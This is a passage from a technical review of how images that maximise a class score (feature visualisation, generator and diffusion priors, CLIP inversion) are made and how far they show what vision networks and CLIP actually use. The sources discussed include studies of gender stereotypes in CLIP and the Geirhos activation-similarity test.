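They take this as evidence that the method is stable, since even the worst of these images were more recognisable than those from the other methods. That's fair, but the test also shows that much of the recognisable content depends on which photographs they chose. When they chose photographs without regard to the class, the images lost their coherence. Using test photographs instead of training photographs made little difference, and CLIP still recognised 61.6% of the images. So VITAL isn't merely recovering pictures the network has memorised, but the test photographs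 also show the class, and the recognisable content could still come from them.

The main answer to the problem is a second version of VITAL, which multiplies each response by its relevance, an estimate of how much that response contributed to the class score. To calculate relevance, it divides the score among the units of the last layer, then among the units of the layer before, and so on back through the network. The final weights now affect the result. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture lost the stem and kept the cap and its colouring.

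Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people find the whole mushroom easier to understand, but the cap alone is closer to what the network uses. Their main results for class images, including the percentages in the comparison, come from the more recognisable version, which doesn't use relevance. The claim to show the network's reasoning fits the version with relevance better.

Relevance did help them find a possible fault. They used VITAL to visualise the three units most relevant to "pineapple". The pictures suggested that some of these units respond to groups of fruit, which are common in the training photographs of pineapples. As with the dumbbells, someone would still have to test this on photographs, for example by showing the network mixed fruit without a pineapple.

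### Details that a generator can supply

A generator network is a much stronger prior. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used one that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. It had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the internal responses of CaffeNet. A second network was trained alongside it to distinguish its pictures from real ones, which pushed the generator towards realistic results.

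To make a class image, they held both the generator G and the classifier fixed and searched for the code y that maximises

S_c(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient passes from the class score back through the picture to the code. The method also keeps every number in the code within the range typical of real photographs. The search is therefore limited to pictures the generator can produce, and many of them look almost real.

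The image for "lawn mower" showed a mower on grass. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such an image is stronger evidence than a photograph that the classifier has learned to use the grass. The argument works for a search over pixels, where grass appears only if it raises the score. It is weaker with a generator trained on the same kind of photographs, because the generator may put grass under a mower even if the grass doesn't raise the score. *Feature Visualization* raised this general problem in 2017, and Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both give it as their reason for avoiding generators.

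Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator overrides the classifier. They trained three new classifiers, each on 2,000 classes, half of them the ordinary ImageNet classes and half the same classes with altered photographs. For one classifier they cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. When they used the original generator with these classifiers, the images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and blurred details, so the generator does not force every picture to look normal.

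They also used this result to explain the coherent objects in their images. Nguyen and others had suspected in 2014 that classifiers mostly ignore an object's overall structure, but it now seemed that classifiers did learn it. However, the test classifier had to tell whole birds from cut-up ones, which encouraged it to learn structure. An ordinary ImageNet classifier never has to make that distinction, so much of the shape of its coherent birds could still come from the generator.

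Differences in image quality between networks are another sign that the generator contributes. The images were best for CaffeNet, the network whose responses the generator had learned to invert. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50, although both are more accurate classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the signal may also weaken as it passes through a deeper network. Under either explanation, a less convincing picture from ResNet-50 doesn't mean that it has learned less about the class.

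Some images clearly reflected the training data. Images for "school bus" often showed only part of a bus, and just 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed a whole bus in a standard view. When Nguyen and colleagues moved those photographs into a separate class and trained a new classifier, the image for the new class showed an entire bus with wheels and windows.

### A control for the prior

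One way to measure the prior's contribution is to run the same search on a network damaged in a known way. The simplest change is to swap the final weights of two classes, as in the example above. The expected result for each method follows from what its search uses.

| Method | What it takes from photographs | Image for "ostrich" after a swap with "bell pepper" |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | Typical relations between colours | Bell pepper |
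| MACO | Average strength of each wave | Bell pepper |
| DeepInversion | Means and variances over all classes | Bell pepper |
| VITAL without relevance | Features of 50 photographs of the class | Ostrich |
| Generator | How to draw ImageNet pictures | Bell pepper |

Passing this test shows that the class score controls which object appears, but not that it controls every detail. To find out where the grass comes from, one could train two classifiers on the same photographs, but with the grass edited out of the lawn mower photographs for one of them. If the same generator drew grass for both, the grass would probably come from the generator. A run on a network with entirely random weights would also show what the prior tends to draw when the score reflects nothing learned from photographs.

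An easier check, which needs no new training, is to replace the grass in the finished image with another natural background and see whether the class score falls. This would show whether the grass matters in that image, but not whether the classifier relies on grass in photographs.

A prior can also hide something that the classifier uses. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image, including one that reveals a spurious feature, may need to differ from natural pictures. Suppose all the training photographs of one class carry a faint watermark of fine stripes, and the classifier has learned to recognise it. An unrestricted search would make the stripes very strong, but MACO could only move them, because it fixes their magnitude at the average for natural photographs. The image could then show mostly the object, even though the watermark might be the most important thing to find.

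Making the images look more natural also lowers their class scores. When Fel and colleagues removed both the random crops and the added noise from MACO, the average class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images moved further from photographs of the class. A researcher therefore has to choose how much of the score to give up for a more natural image.

### Sampling many images instead of finding one maximum

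Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this choice explicit. Instead of looking for one best image, they define a whole distribution of images:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

Here p(x) is how probable the image x is among natural images, s(x) is the score under study, and β sets how strongly the score counts. When β = 0, q is the distribution of natural images. As β grows, images with high scores become more common. Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with at least a given average score, q differs least from p (as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare distributions).

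An invented example with four kinds of picture shows how it works. Suppose s is the score for "lawn mower".

| Picture | p | s | Share of q at β = 1 | Share of q at β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn without a mower | 90% | 0 | 51% | 6% |
| Mower on grass | 9% | 2 | 38% | 13% |
| Mower in a shop | 1% | 3 | 11% | 6% |
| Adversarial static | one in 10¹² | 20 | 0.03% | 75% |

Maximising the score alone would pick the static. At β = 1, the prior makes the static very rare, and the samples include mowers both on grass and in a shop. At β = 1.5, the static dominates the samples again. Whether the formula excludes adversarial images therefore depends on how small p is for them and how large β is.

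Ordinary activation maximisation with a regulariser also fits this scheme. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x), where R is the penalty, is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so the regulariser acts as a rough substitute for p. The search returns only the peak of that distribution.

An image at a peak of the probability distribution can be very unlike sampled images. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. The chance of all heads is less than one in 10²²¹. Similarly, the most probable image has every detail at its most favourable value, which almost never happens in a sample.

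Zhou and colleagues prove this for a bell-curve distribution in d independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The peak is at zero, but samples lie about √d from it. The chance that a sample falls within half that distance is at most exp(−9d/64). For an image with 150,528 values, that is less than one in 10⁹¹⁹³.

For the two-pixel classifier from the first section, suppose the score is 3x + y and p is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 for each pixel. With β = 1, q is the same bell curve moved to (3, 1), the class image found earlier. In two dimensions, many samples lie near this peak, but with 150,528 values, a typical sample would be about 388 away from it and would look mostly like noise.

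The peak in this example is atypical but still useful, because it is also the average of all the samples and so shows what they have in common without the noise. The problem is more serious for real pictures, where q may contain several different kinds of image, such as mowers on grass and mowers in shops, and a single peak can show only one of them.

To draw samples, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as p. At each step from noise to picture, their method predicts the finished picture, computes the gradient of s at that prediction, and moves the current picture slightly in the direction that raises s. This only approximates sampling from q, because exact sampling would require a correction that can't be calculated in practice.

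They tested the method on DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. For scores, they used the strengths of internal features, extracted with a variant of a sparse autoencoder, instead of class scores. For 100 randomly chosen features, they compared the method's images with those from MACO and DiffExplainer, the prompt-based method of Pennisi and colleagues, at similar response strengths.

Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made it. The average human rating was about 2.9 for the new method and roughly 2 for each of the others. All six raters rated the new method highest, but individual people's average ratings for MACO ranged from 1.02 to 2.77. The ratings show that the images are easier to interpret, but not that the interpretation is correct, because a diffusion model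 can make almost any set of pictures look more coherent.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the prior by replacing the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, while keeping the DINOv3 features fixed. An automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.579 to 0.479, though it stayed above MACO's 0.423. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the result, and acknowledge that even a broad one favours natural-looking explanations and may miss unnatural evidence that the model uses. Comparing the concepts that people named under each prior would have been more informative than comparing image quality.

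A feature related to tennis shows the benefit of sampling most clearly. At low strengths, the samples showed green surfaces and white lines like a court's, usually without an obvious ball. As the strength increased, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings became more varied. A search for the maximum would probably have shown the ball and missed the court. Zhou and colleagues applied their method only to internal features, so it is still unknown whether class scores behave the same way.

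## Images that best match a sentence: stereotypes found in CLIP

An ImageNet classifier has class images only for its 1,000 labels. CLIP accepts any text, so a researcher can search for the image that best matches a whole sentence. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues did this in 2024 to look for stereotypes, and nearly all their images for "A successful student in university" appeared to show men. Tests on photographs confirm that CLIP has gender biases, but the biases appear much milder in those tests than in the class images.

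### How CLIP scores an image against a text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with a text. An image encoder V turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder T turns a text into a list of the same length. These lists are called embeddings. The score of image I for text t is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

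cos(V(I), T(t)) = V(I) · T(t) / (‖V(I)‖ ‖T(t)‖)

It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training used 32,768 pairs at a time. Each step adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity between each picture and its own text, and to lower its similarity to the other 32,767 texts. To get probabilities, the program multiplied the similarities by a learned number, capped at 100, and applied the softmax. Small differences in similarity can therefore produce large differences in probability. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to "a dog" and 0.25 to "a cat". With a multiplier of 100, the scores are 28 and 25, and the probability of "a dog" is 95%.

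CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with a text written for each class and choosing the most similar text. The similarity serves as the class score. Nobody labelled the training pictures by class, so CLIP's associations come from whatever people wrote next to pictures online.

### Searching for the best image

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, held CLIP fixed and searched for the image x that maximises

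cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − a · TV(x) − b · ‖x‖₁

Here p is the sentence, or prompt, and A is a random alteration of the image. TV(x), the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values. The numbers a and b set the strength of these two penalties.

The search starts from random noise at 64 × 64 pixels. At every step, the program randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and recolours several copies of the image, adds noise to about half of them, and adjusts the image to raise the copies' average match to the sentence. It increases the resolution to 128 × 128 pixels after 900 steps and to 224 × 224 after 1,800, and stops after 3,400. Because the image starts small, the search has to settle the broad shapes before it can add fine detail.

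The method uses no image generator or photographs that could have added men to the results. Many of the images are recognisable and combine several ideas, as in the image of a panda working as a mad scientist.

Word order affects the image less than one might expect. For "A big dog chasing a small kitten", the search produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues relate this to earlier experiments in which shuffling a sentence's words barely changed CLIP's score. The image may therefore show what CLIP associates with the words, but not how the sentence connects them.

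### Men, women and professions

For each prompt, Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images with one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, and used another, ViT-B/32, to label each image "man" or "woman".

| Prompt (professions shortened) | Images labelled "man" |
|---|---|
| A successful student in university | 98 |
| A person with a high-paying job | 96 |
| A person with a low-paying job | 97 |
| A thief, dangerous person, criminal | 96 |
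| Firefighter | 99 |
| Construction worker | 99 |
| Mechanic | 97 |
| Nurse | 0 |
| Kindergarten teacher | 0 |
| Midwife | 0 |

More than 99% of the images received the matching label when the student prompt specified a gender, and at least 98% did with the other prompts.

The results for professions fit familiar stereotypes. The student result is harder to interpret, because high-paying jobs, low-paying jobs and crime all gave almost the same share of men. CLIP may associate people in general with men unless the sentence suggests a woman. Running the search for "a person" and "a student" would help distinguish this default from a stereotype about success.

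The training data may be one reason for such a default. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection that others have used to train versions of CLIP. The software labeled 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. Men were therefore only about 55% of the people with a clear label, far below the 96% to 98% in the class images. Men were also 57% more common than expected in pictures whose captions contained words about crime, so the result for the "criminal" prompt may reflect a specific association between men and crime as well as a general default.

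Part of the skew may already be present in CLIP's text embeddings. According to *Bias Begets Bias* (2024), CLIP's embedding of "firefighter" is closer to that of "male firefighter" (similarity 0.971) than to that of "female firefighter" (0.919).

### Sexual images from innocuous prompts

Some ordinary prompts, including "A beautiful landscape" and "The map of the African continent", produced images that an automatic safety checker flagged as sexual. Many images for the prompt about a successful female student showed partial nudity, which the prompt had not mentioned.

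Kazemi and colleagues also used the names of nine celebrities as prompts and made 100 images for each name with three versions of CLIP that had the same design but different training data.

| Training data | Average number flagged per 100 images |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's undisclosed collection | 43 |
| LAION-400M | 25 |
| LAION-2B, a larger public collection | 14 |

The rates varied widely between names and were generally higher for women. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the original training data probably contained a lot of sexual material and needed better filtering. The differences between the models support a link to the data, although the models may also have been trained differently.

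The landscape images are weaker evidence, and we can't conclude from them that CLIP associates real landscapes with sex. Kazemi and colleagues found that the words closest to the prompt's embedding were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", while those closest to the finished image's embedding included many obscenities. The search had raised the image's similarity to the landscape prompt, but nothing stopped it from raising the similarity to unrelated words too. The earlier class images for "grocery store", which a network classified as "fig", had the same problem.

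### How a maximum exaggerates a small preference

Suppose two versions of a picture are equally natural and differ only in whether the student is a man or a woman, and CLIP scores the man slightly higher. Under the weighting p · exp(βs) from the previous section, the odds in favour of the man are exp(β × score difference) to 1. The share of men is then as follows.

| Difference in score | β = 50 | β = 100 | β = 200 |
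|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

With the difference fixed at 0.02, increasing the score's weight, β, raises the share of men from 73% to 98%. A perfect search for the maximum corresponds to an infinite β, so it would draw a man every time, however small the difference. Real searches start from different noise and can get stuck at a local optimum, which may be why a few women still appeared.

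The 98% therefore reflects how hard the search pushes for a high score as well as the model's bias. It is fairly good evidence that CLIP's scores favour men for this prompt, since otherwise the search should have produced about as many women. The images of nurses and midwives show that the search readily draws women. But we can't infer from the 98% how strongly the scores favour men.

In a more recent experiment, optimisation changed the gender of people who were already in the picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave text-to-image generators neutral prompts, each about one of 15 occupations, and looked for starting noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender. They then adjusted the noise over 100 steps to raise the picture's score from CLIP or a similar model.

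With CLIP, more than 26% of the pictures first labelled as women were later labelled as men. The switch was far from complete, probably because the generator and the starting noise limited how much the picture could change. The generator could also have caused some of the switching, since the neutral prompt no longer asked for a woman.

The experiment provides better evidence about race. When Abdel Magid and colleagues raised the CLIP score, 36.2% of the pictures of non-White people turned into pictures labelled White. When they lowered the score instead, the labels mostly stayed the same. The generator alone can't easily explain why the direction of the search mattered.

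They also found a similar pattern of sexual images with PickScore, a model that started from CLIP and learned from people's choices between pictures. Raising its score increased the share of pictures flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. People's preferences may have added to any bias from CLIP, so this result doesn't show how much of the effect is due to CLIP itself.

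### Can one CLIP model label another's images?

Kazemi and colleagues used a second CLIP model to label the images, and it may share the biases of the first. If an image shows a vague figure with a laptop and a graduation cap, the second model may label the figure "man" because it also associates students with men.

Two facts make a large error less likely. The second model labelled all 100 images for the female student as women, so it doesn't call every artificial figure a man. Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP was more than 95% accurate at labelling gender in face photographs, across all the racial groups they tested. But clear photographs and prompts that specify a gender are easy cases, and neutral prompts are the most likely to produce vague figures.

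*Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) compared the gender labels that CLIP and DeepFace, a separate face-analysis program, gave to 140 people in generated pictures of doctors. The two agreed on 84%. In nearly all the disagreements, CLIP chose "female" and DeepFace chose "male", the opposite of the suspected error. The generated pictures were probably clearer than images optimised pixel by pixel. Asking a few people to label Kazemi and colleagues' images, with "can't tell" as an option, would be a more direct check.

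### What photographs show

Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they found may not appear in ordinary use of CLIP. One could test this by comparing how closely CLIP matches photographs of male and female students to "A successful student in university", using photographs that are alike in setting, clothing and pose. The gap between the two groups' average scores would measure the bias. One would also need to compare that gap with the ordinary variation between photographs, because a gap of 0.01 matters less if changing the background can shift the score by 0.05.

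Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, made a similar measurement for 100 occupations. They used the top 100 Google Image results for each occupation, with gender labels from crowd workers, and computed the gap between CLIP's average similarity for pictures of men and for pictures of women. The gap averaged 0.0111 in absolute value. Some of this gap is probably chance, and the pictures of men and women may also have differed in other ways.

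This gap is close to the middle row of the exaggeration table, and would give the favoured gender about 64% at β = 50 and 90% at β = 200. So a modest preference on photographs could produce an almost uniform set of class images.

The comparison for the "criminal" prompt is rougher. Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 face photographs using a list of labels that included "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". It gave one of these labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. In a set with equal numbers of each, about 63% of the people given these labels would be men, compared with 96% of the people in the class images for the "criminal" prompt. Even the smaller imbalance could cause serious harm if someone used CLIP to screen people.

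Wang and colleagues used CLIP to search a collection of everyday photographs with gender-neutral queries, and a little under two thirds of the people in the top ten results were men. This could happen without any bias in CLIP if the collection contained more men than women.

*VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by collecting 690 photographs covering 23 occupations, balanced by gender. The models it tested mostly ranked men higher. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) measured CLIP's imbalance on the same photographs, and its figure corresponds to the favoured gender taking about 65% of the top places. The underlying preference is probably weaker than 65% suggests, because picking the top few photographs is a mild form of maximisation, and a short list will rarely be perfectly balanced even if the ranking ignores gender.

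*SocialCounterfactuals* also comes close to the ideal of matched pictures, though its images are generated. It includes sets that keep the occupation and scene the same while changing gender, race or build. For several occupations, CLIP's top results showed no gender imbalance, and for "doctor" they included slightly more women than men. In Radford and colleagues' test on photographs of members of the US Congress, however, CLIP attached the label "doctor" more often to men. The answer evidently depends on the pictures and on how one asks the question.

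Abdel Magid and colleagues scored similar sets with five models, including CLIP, and found the largest gender gaps for prompts about occupations. The models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women higher for jobs that mostly women do. Men still scored higher for many jobs held mainly by women, but the reverse did not happen. This fits a general male default combined with stereotypes about particular jobs, as the class images had suggested.

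Girrbach and colleagues made the largest measurement, using 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they measured whether CLIP models trained on LAION-400M gave a higher similarity to pictures of women or of men, and divided the gap by the ordinary variation in similarity across the pictures. They also counted how often each word appeared in captions of training pictures that showed only women or only men. For one of these models, a straight-line fit to the caption counts explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the gaps, depending on which test pictures they used.

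This is much stronger evidence that CLIP learns gender associations from its training data than any number of class images would be, because it compares that data with the model's scores on unoptimised pictures. None of these studies tested the sentence about the successful student, so the size of that bias is still unknown.

### Where the realism comes from

The images that Kazemi and colleagues produced are recognisable but still look artificial. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got more natural-looking pictures from CLIP by building the image from layers of different resolutions:

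I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

Each P_r is an image of r × r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. The program enlarges these images to full size and adds them together, and the tanh function keeps the result within the allowed brightness range. The search changes all the images at once. Kazemi and colleagues also went from coarse to fine, but one resolution at a time.

Ignoring the tanh, suppose one value in a coarse layer covers 100 pixels of the final picture. If the score would rise by 0.1 for each unit of extra brightness in any of these pixels, the gradient for the coarse value is 100 × 0.1 = 10. A gradient step then moves each pixel in proportion to 10 + 0.1, 101 times as far as if the search had changed only single pixels. If half the pixels should get brighter and half darker, their effects on the coarse value cancel, and each pixel moves in proportion to only 0.1. Broad shapes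 therefore grow much faster than static. As with the Fourier search, static can still score just as highly, but the search is less likely to reach it.

Fort and Whitaker ran the search for 100 steps on three CLIP models together, with random shifts and added noise, though they report one model is enough. In their comparison, changing the pixels directly produced noise. Using several models and random alterations added some structure, but only the version with layers gave a coherent picture. They conclude that models trained to recognise images also contain rich knowledge of how to generate them.

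CLIP gives high scores both to noise and to natural-looking pictures, so a high score alone doesn't make a picture realistic. The preference for broad, smooth shapes comes from the layers, but content such as the plume above a volcano or the cross on the Swiss flag must come from CLIP, because the layers contain no information about it. Fort and Whitaker also show that the strengths of broad and fine waves in their images match those in natural photographs, but this is weak evidence of realism because random cloud-like patterns can have the same balance.

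The model also affects how natural the images look. Kazemi and colleagues ran their search on CLIP models trained on 12 million, 15 million and 400 million image-text pairs, and the two models trained on less data gave visibly worse images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that a plain search gives mostly noise on ordinary CLIP but recognisable content on adversarially trained CLIP, as it did on the robust ImageNet classifiers. The images were more realistic when the target was the embedding of another picture instead of a text. The paper suggests this is because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in somewhat separate regions, so an image that matches a text very closely may have to be unlike any photograph.

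*Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) made the search faster. It repeated two of Kazemi and colleagues' prompts, including the one about the dog and the kitten, and obtained meaningful images in fewer steps.

Making the images more natural would not stop the exaggeration, because these methods still look for the highest similarity they can reach. Like other priors, it can also hide something the model responds to. Fort and Whitaker found that their search tended to produce pictures containing the words of the prompt, so they added "Optical Character Recognition" as a second prompt with a negative weight. The letters disappeared and the pictures looked better, but the letters had accurately shown that CLIP gives high scores to written words. A person checking the model would want to see them, just like the feeders in the hummingbird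 images.

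## Whether a class image explains how the network processes photographs

The CLIP studies suggest that a class image can exaggerate a preference that is fairly mild on photographs. A class image could also mislead if it gets its high score through units that do little when the network processes a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues tested for this by comparing the activity that class images and photographs of the same class produced in each layer of a network. The activity was quite different through most of the network.

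### Comparing the activity in each layer

Geirhos and colleagues used Inception-V1, the ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They picked ten classes at random and made ten images for each with the Fourier search of Olah and colleagues. They compared these images with validation photographs that the network had classified correctly. They studied class scores instead of hidden units because it is clear what a class score is supposed to respond to.

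For each layer, they recorded the activations that two pictures produced and computed Spearman's rank correlation between them. This measure looks only at the order of the activations, from weakest to strongest. It is 1 if the order is the same for both pictures, near 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a layer had just four units:

| What the unit responds to | First cat photograph | Second cat photograph | Class image for "cat" |
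|---|---|---|---|
| Paws | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Wings | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Sky | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

For n units without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a unit's two ranks. Only sky and grass swap ranks between the two photographs, so the correlation is 0.8. The class image has a correlation of 0.2 with the first photograph and 0.4 with the second, mainly because it activates the wing unit. It also produces much stronger activations, but this doesn't affect the ranks, which is an advantage here because class images tend to produce extreme activations.

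Photographs of different classes also have something in common, such as a blue sky. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the results:

scaled similarity = (r_image − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_image is the average correlation between class images and photographs of their class, r_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means class images are as close to the photographs of their class as those photographs are to one another, and 0 means they are no closer than photographs of different classes are. If the correlation between photographs of different classes averaged 0.2 in the four-unit layer, the class image would get (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.17.

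In Inception-V1, the scaled similarity stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. In many early and middle layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a pizza as to the class image for "cat". Geirhos and colleagues accept that a class image may differ from photographs in fine details such as edges, but the similarity was also low in layers that earlier researchers had described as responding to parts of objects.

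The rise near the end of the network is weak evidence of similar processing, because the search raises the class score, and the layers just before that score therefore have to respond roughly as they would to photographs of the class. Different activity earlier in the network can still lead to the same result.

Two other measures of correlation led to the same conclusion. The researchers compared only a sample of the possible pairs, because comparing them all would have taken about 1,800 years.

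Perhaps any unusual input, not just a class image, would produce unusual activity. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed r_same and r_different with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the ImageNet classes, which standard classifiers classify somewhat less accurately. NINCO has only photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same thing were more similar to one another than class images were to photographs of their class, except in the last few layers.

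They conclude that ordinary unfamiliarity can't explain the result. This is reasonable, but they compared the unfamiliar photographs only with one another. Line drawings of the ten classes would be a harder test, because people recognise a drawing even though it looks very different from a photograph. If drawings of ostriches also scored near 0 against photographs of ostriches, a low score would be a weaker reason to distrust a class image.

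### What a pass or a failure means

Geirhos and colleagues call the test a necessary but not a sufficient condition for trusting a class image.

To see why the test is necessary, suppose the score for "ostrich" is the sum of two units, one for long necks and one for a certain fine speckle. In photographs, the speckle unit stays near zero, so the neck unit determines the label. An optimiser may find it easier to raise the speckle unit to 20. The resulting image shows something that raises the score, but not how the network labels photographs of ostriches. The test would reveal this difference because the image and the photographs activate different units.

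A failure is weaker evidence than this example suggests, because the correlation gives equal weight to every value in a layer (802,816 in one layer of Inception-V1), whether or not it affects the class score. A picture that shows only the cause of a high score can correlate poorly with photographs because it leaves out much of what they contain. The bird feeder that Neuhaus and colleagues found for "hummingbird" came from an image with no bird in it, yet it correctly predicted mistakes on photographs. A low similarity is therefore evidence against a class image as an account of how the network processes whole photographs, but much weaker evidence against using it as a hint about what the network associates with a label.

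Passing is not sufficient, because an image can resemble the photographs in every respect, including the misleading ones. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training photographs in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. If the image for that unit shows a realistic cow on grass, it will pass, but a viewer will probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

An ordinary photograph of the class also passes the test, since photographs are the standard for comparison. But a photograph doesn't show which part of it caused the network's response, as in the earlier example of the bird on a branch.

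To tell whether the network is responding to the cow or the grass, one has to remove each separately and see how the response changes. Similar activations show that two inputs are close together inside the network, but only an intervention shows what the output depends on. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which deals with maps of the important regions in a photograph, draws the same distinction.

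### Images designed to pass

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, replied to an early version of the paper with a search for images they call prototypes, which do much better on this kind of test. The search changes the pixels directly instead of adjusting the Fourier waves. It first finds an image to which the network gives every class about the same probability. It then raises the class score over 512 steps, while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly rotating, shifting and rescaling the image.

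The comparison between prototypes and images from the Fourier search covered three classes on ResNet-18. The figures are rank correlations with photographs of the class, averaged over all layers.

| Class | Fourier search | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Flute | 0.31 | 0.54 |

They then tested prototypes for 11 random classes on two networks.

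| Network | Prototypes | Photographs of the class | Photographs of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Inception-V1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

On average, the prototypes were closer to the class than its own photographs were. For the Inception-V1 averages, Geirhos and colleagues' formula gives (0.56 − 0.40) / (0.50 − 0.40) = 1.6.

This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier results, because Tagade and Rumbelow compared each picture with the average activations of 100 photographs, not with single photographs. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each photograph. If two photographs have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, and whatever they don't share is random, each will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the average of many such photographs. An image with fewer peculiarities of its own will have a higher correlation with that average.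 A prototype that has a higher correlation than the photographs is therefore more typical of the class than they are, as a prototype should be, but the network doesn't necessarily process it more naturally than a photograph.

The averages also hide variation between layers. The prototypes were closer than individual photographs to the class average in 147 of 224 layers of Inception-V1, but in only 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18.

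Tagade and Rumbelow's unscaled results also show a weakness of the scaled measure. The three correlations are close together through most of both networks and separate clearly only near the end. If photographs of the same class have a correlation of 0.42 in some layer and photographs of different classes have a correlation of 0.40, a change of 0.01 in the class image's correlation changes its scaled similarity by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the gap was below 0.01, which removes only the most extreme cases. I would therefore put little weight on the exact scaled value in any one early layer.

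The prototypes pass partly because the method was, in effect, tuned to the test. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of settings for the random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, and kept the one whose image produced activations most like those of photographs. However, they tuned the settings only on ResNet-18 and a single class, "goldfish". Goldfish were not among the 11 classes they tested afterwards, and the prototypes did at least as well on Inception-V1. The improvement therefore seems to be real, although it would be more convincing if they had chosen the settings by some other criterion.

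The same concern applies more strongly to methods that explicitly aim for similar activations. VITAL, Görgün and colleagues' method, adjusts the image to match the network's responses to photographs, so a high similarity would be expected.

Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start from a photograph x₀ and exaggerate whatever raises a chosen score. They look for the image x that maximises

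S_c(τ(x)) − λ‖A(τ(x)) − A(τ(x₀))‖

Here τ is a random crop with some added noise, and A gives the responses of an early layer. The second term penalises changes that move those responses away from the original photograph's. The search can change the photograph freely when λ = 0 and hardly at all when λ is very large.

The penalty applies to changes in an early layer because a penalty on pixel changes tends to leave faint patterns all over the background. A faint stripe changes each pixel very little but strongly affects the units that detect edges, so the early-layer penalty discourages it.

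To test the method, Hamblin and colleagues altered 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, raising the score of the correct class in each. They then measured how similar each altered photograph's activations were to those of other photographs of the class. They did not compare it with its own original, because that similarity would have been trivially high.

With a moderate λ, the altered photographs were on average more similar to other photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. With λ = 0, which removes the penalty, the activations drifted away from those of photographs and toward those of ordinary class images. Much of the similarity therefore came from the penalty, not just from starting with a photograph. With a very large λ, similarity was excellent in the early layers but fell in the later ones.

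The method also partly guarantees this result. The starting photograph would pass the test unchanged, and the penalty keeps the early layers' responses close to their responses to that photograph. The later layers' responses also stayed close to those typical of the class, even though the search had changed the picture. This is more informative, but raising the class score would tend to produce such responses anyway.

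The method helps most with questions about a particular photograph. In one example, the network labelled a barber's shop as a truck. Exaggerating what raised the "truck" score turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. This suggests that the curtain caused the error, which one could test by removing it from the photograph.

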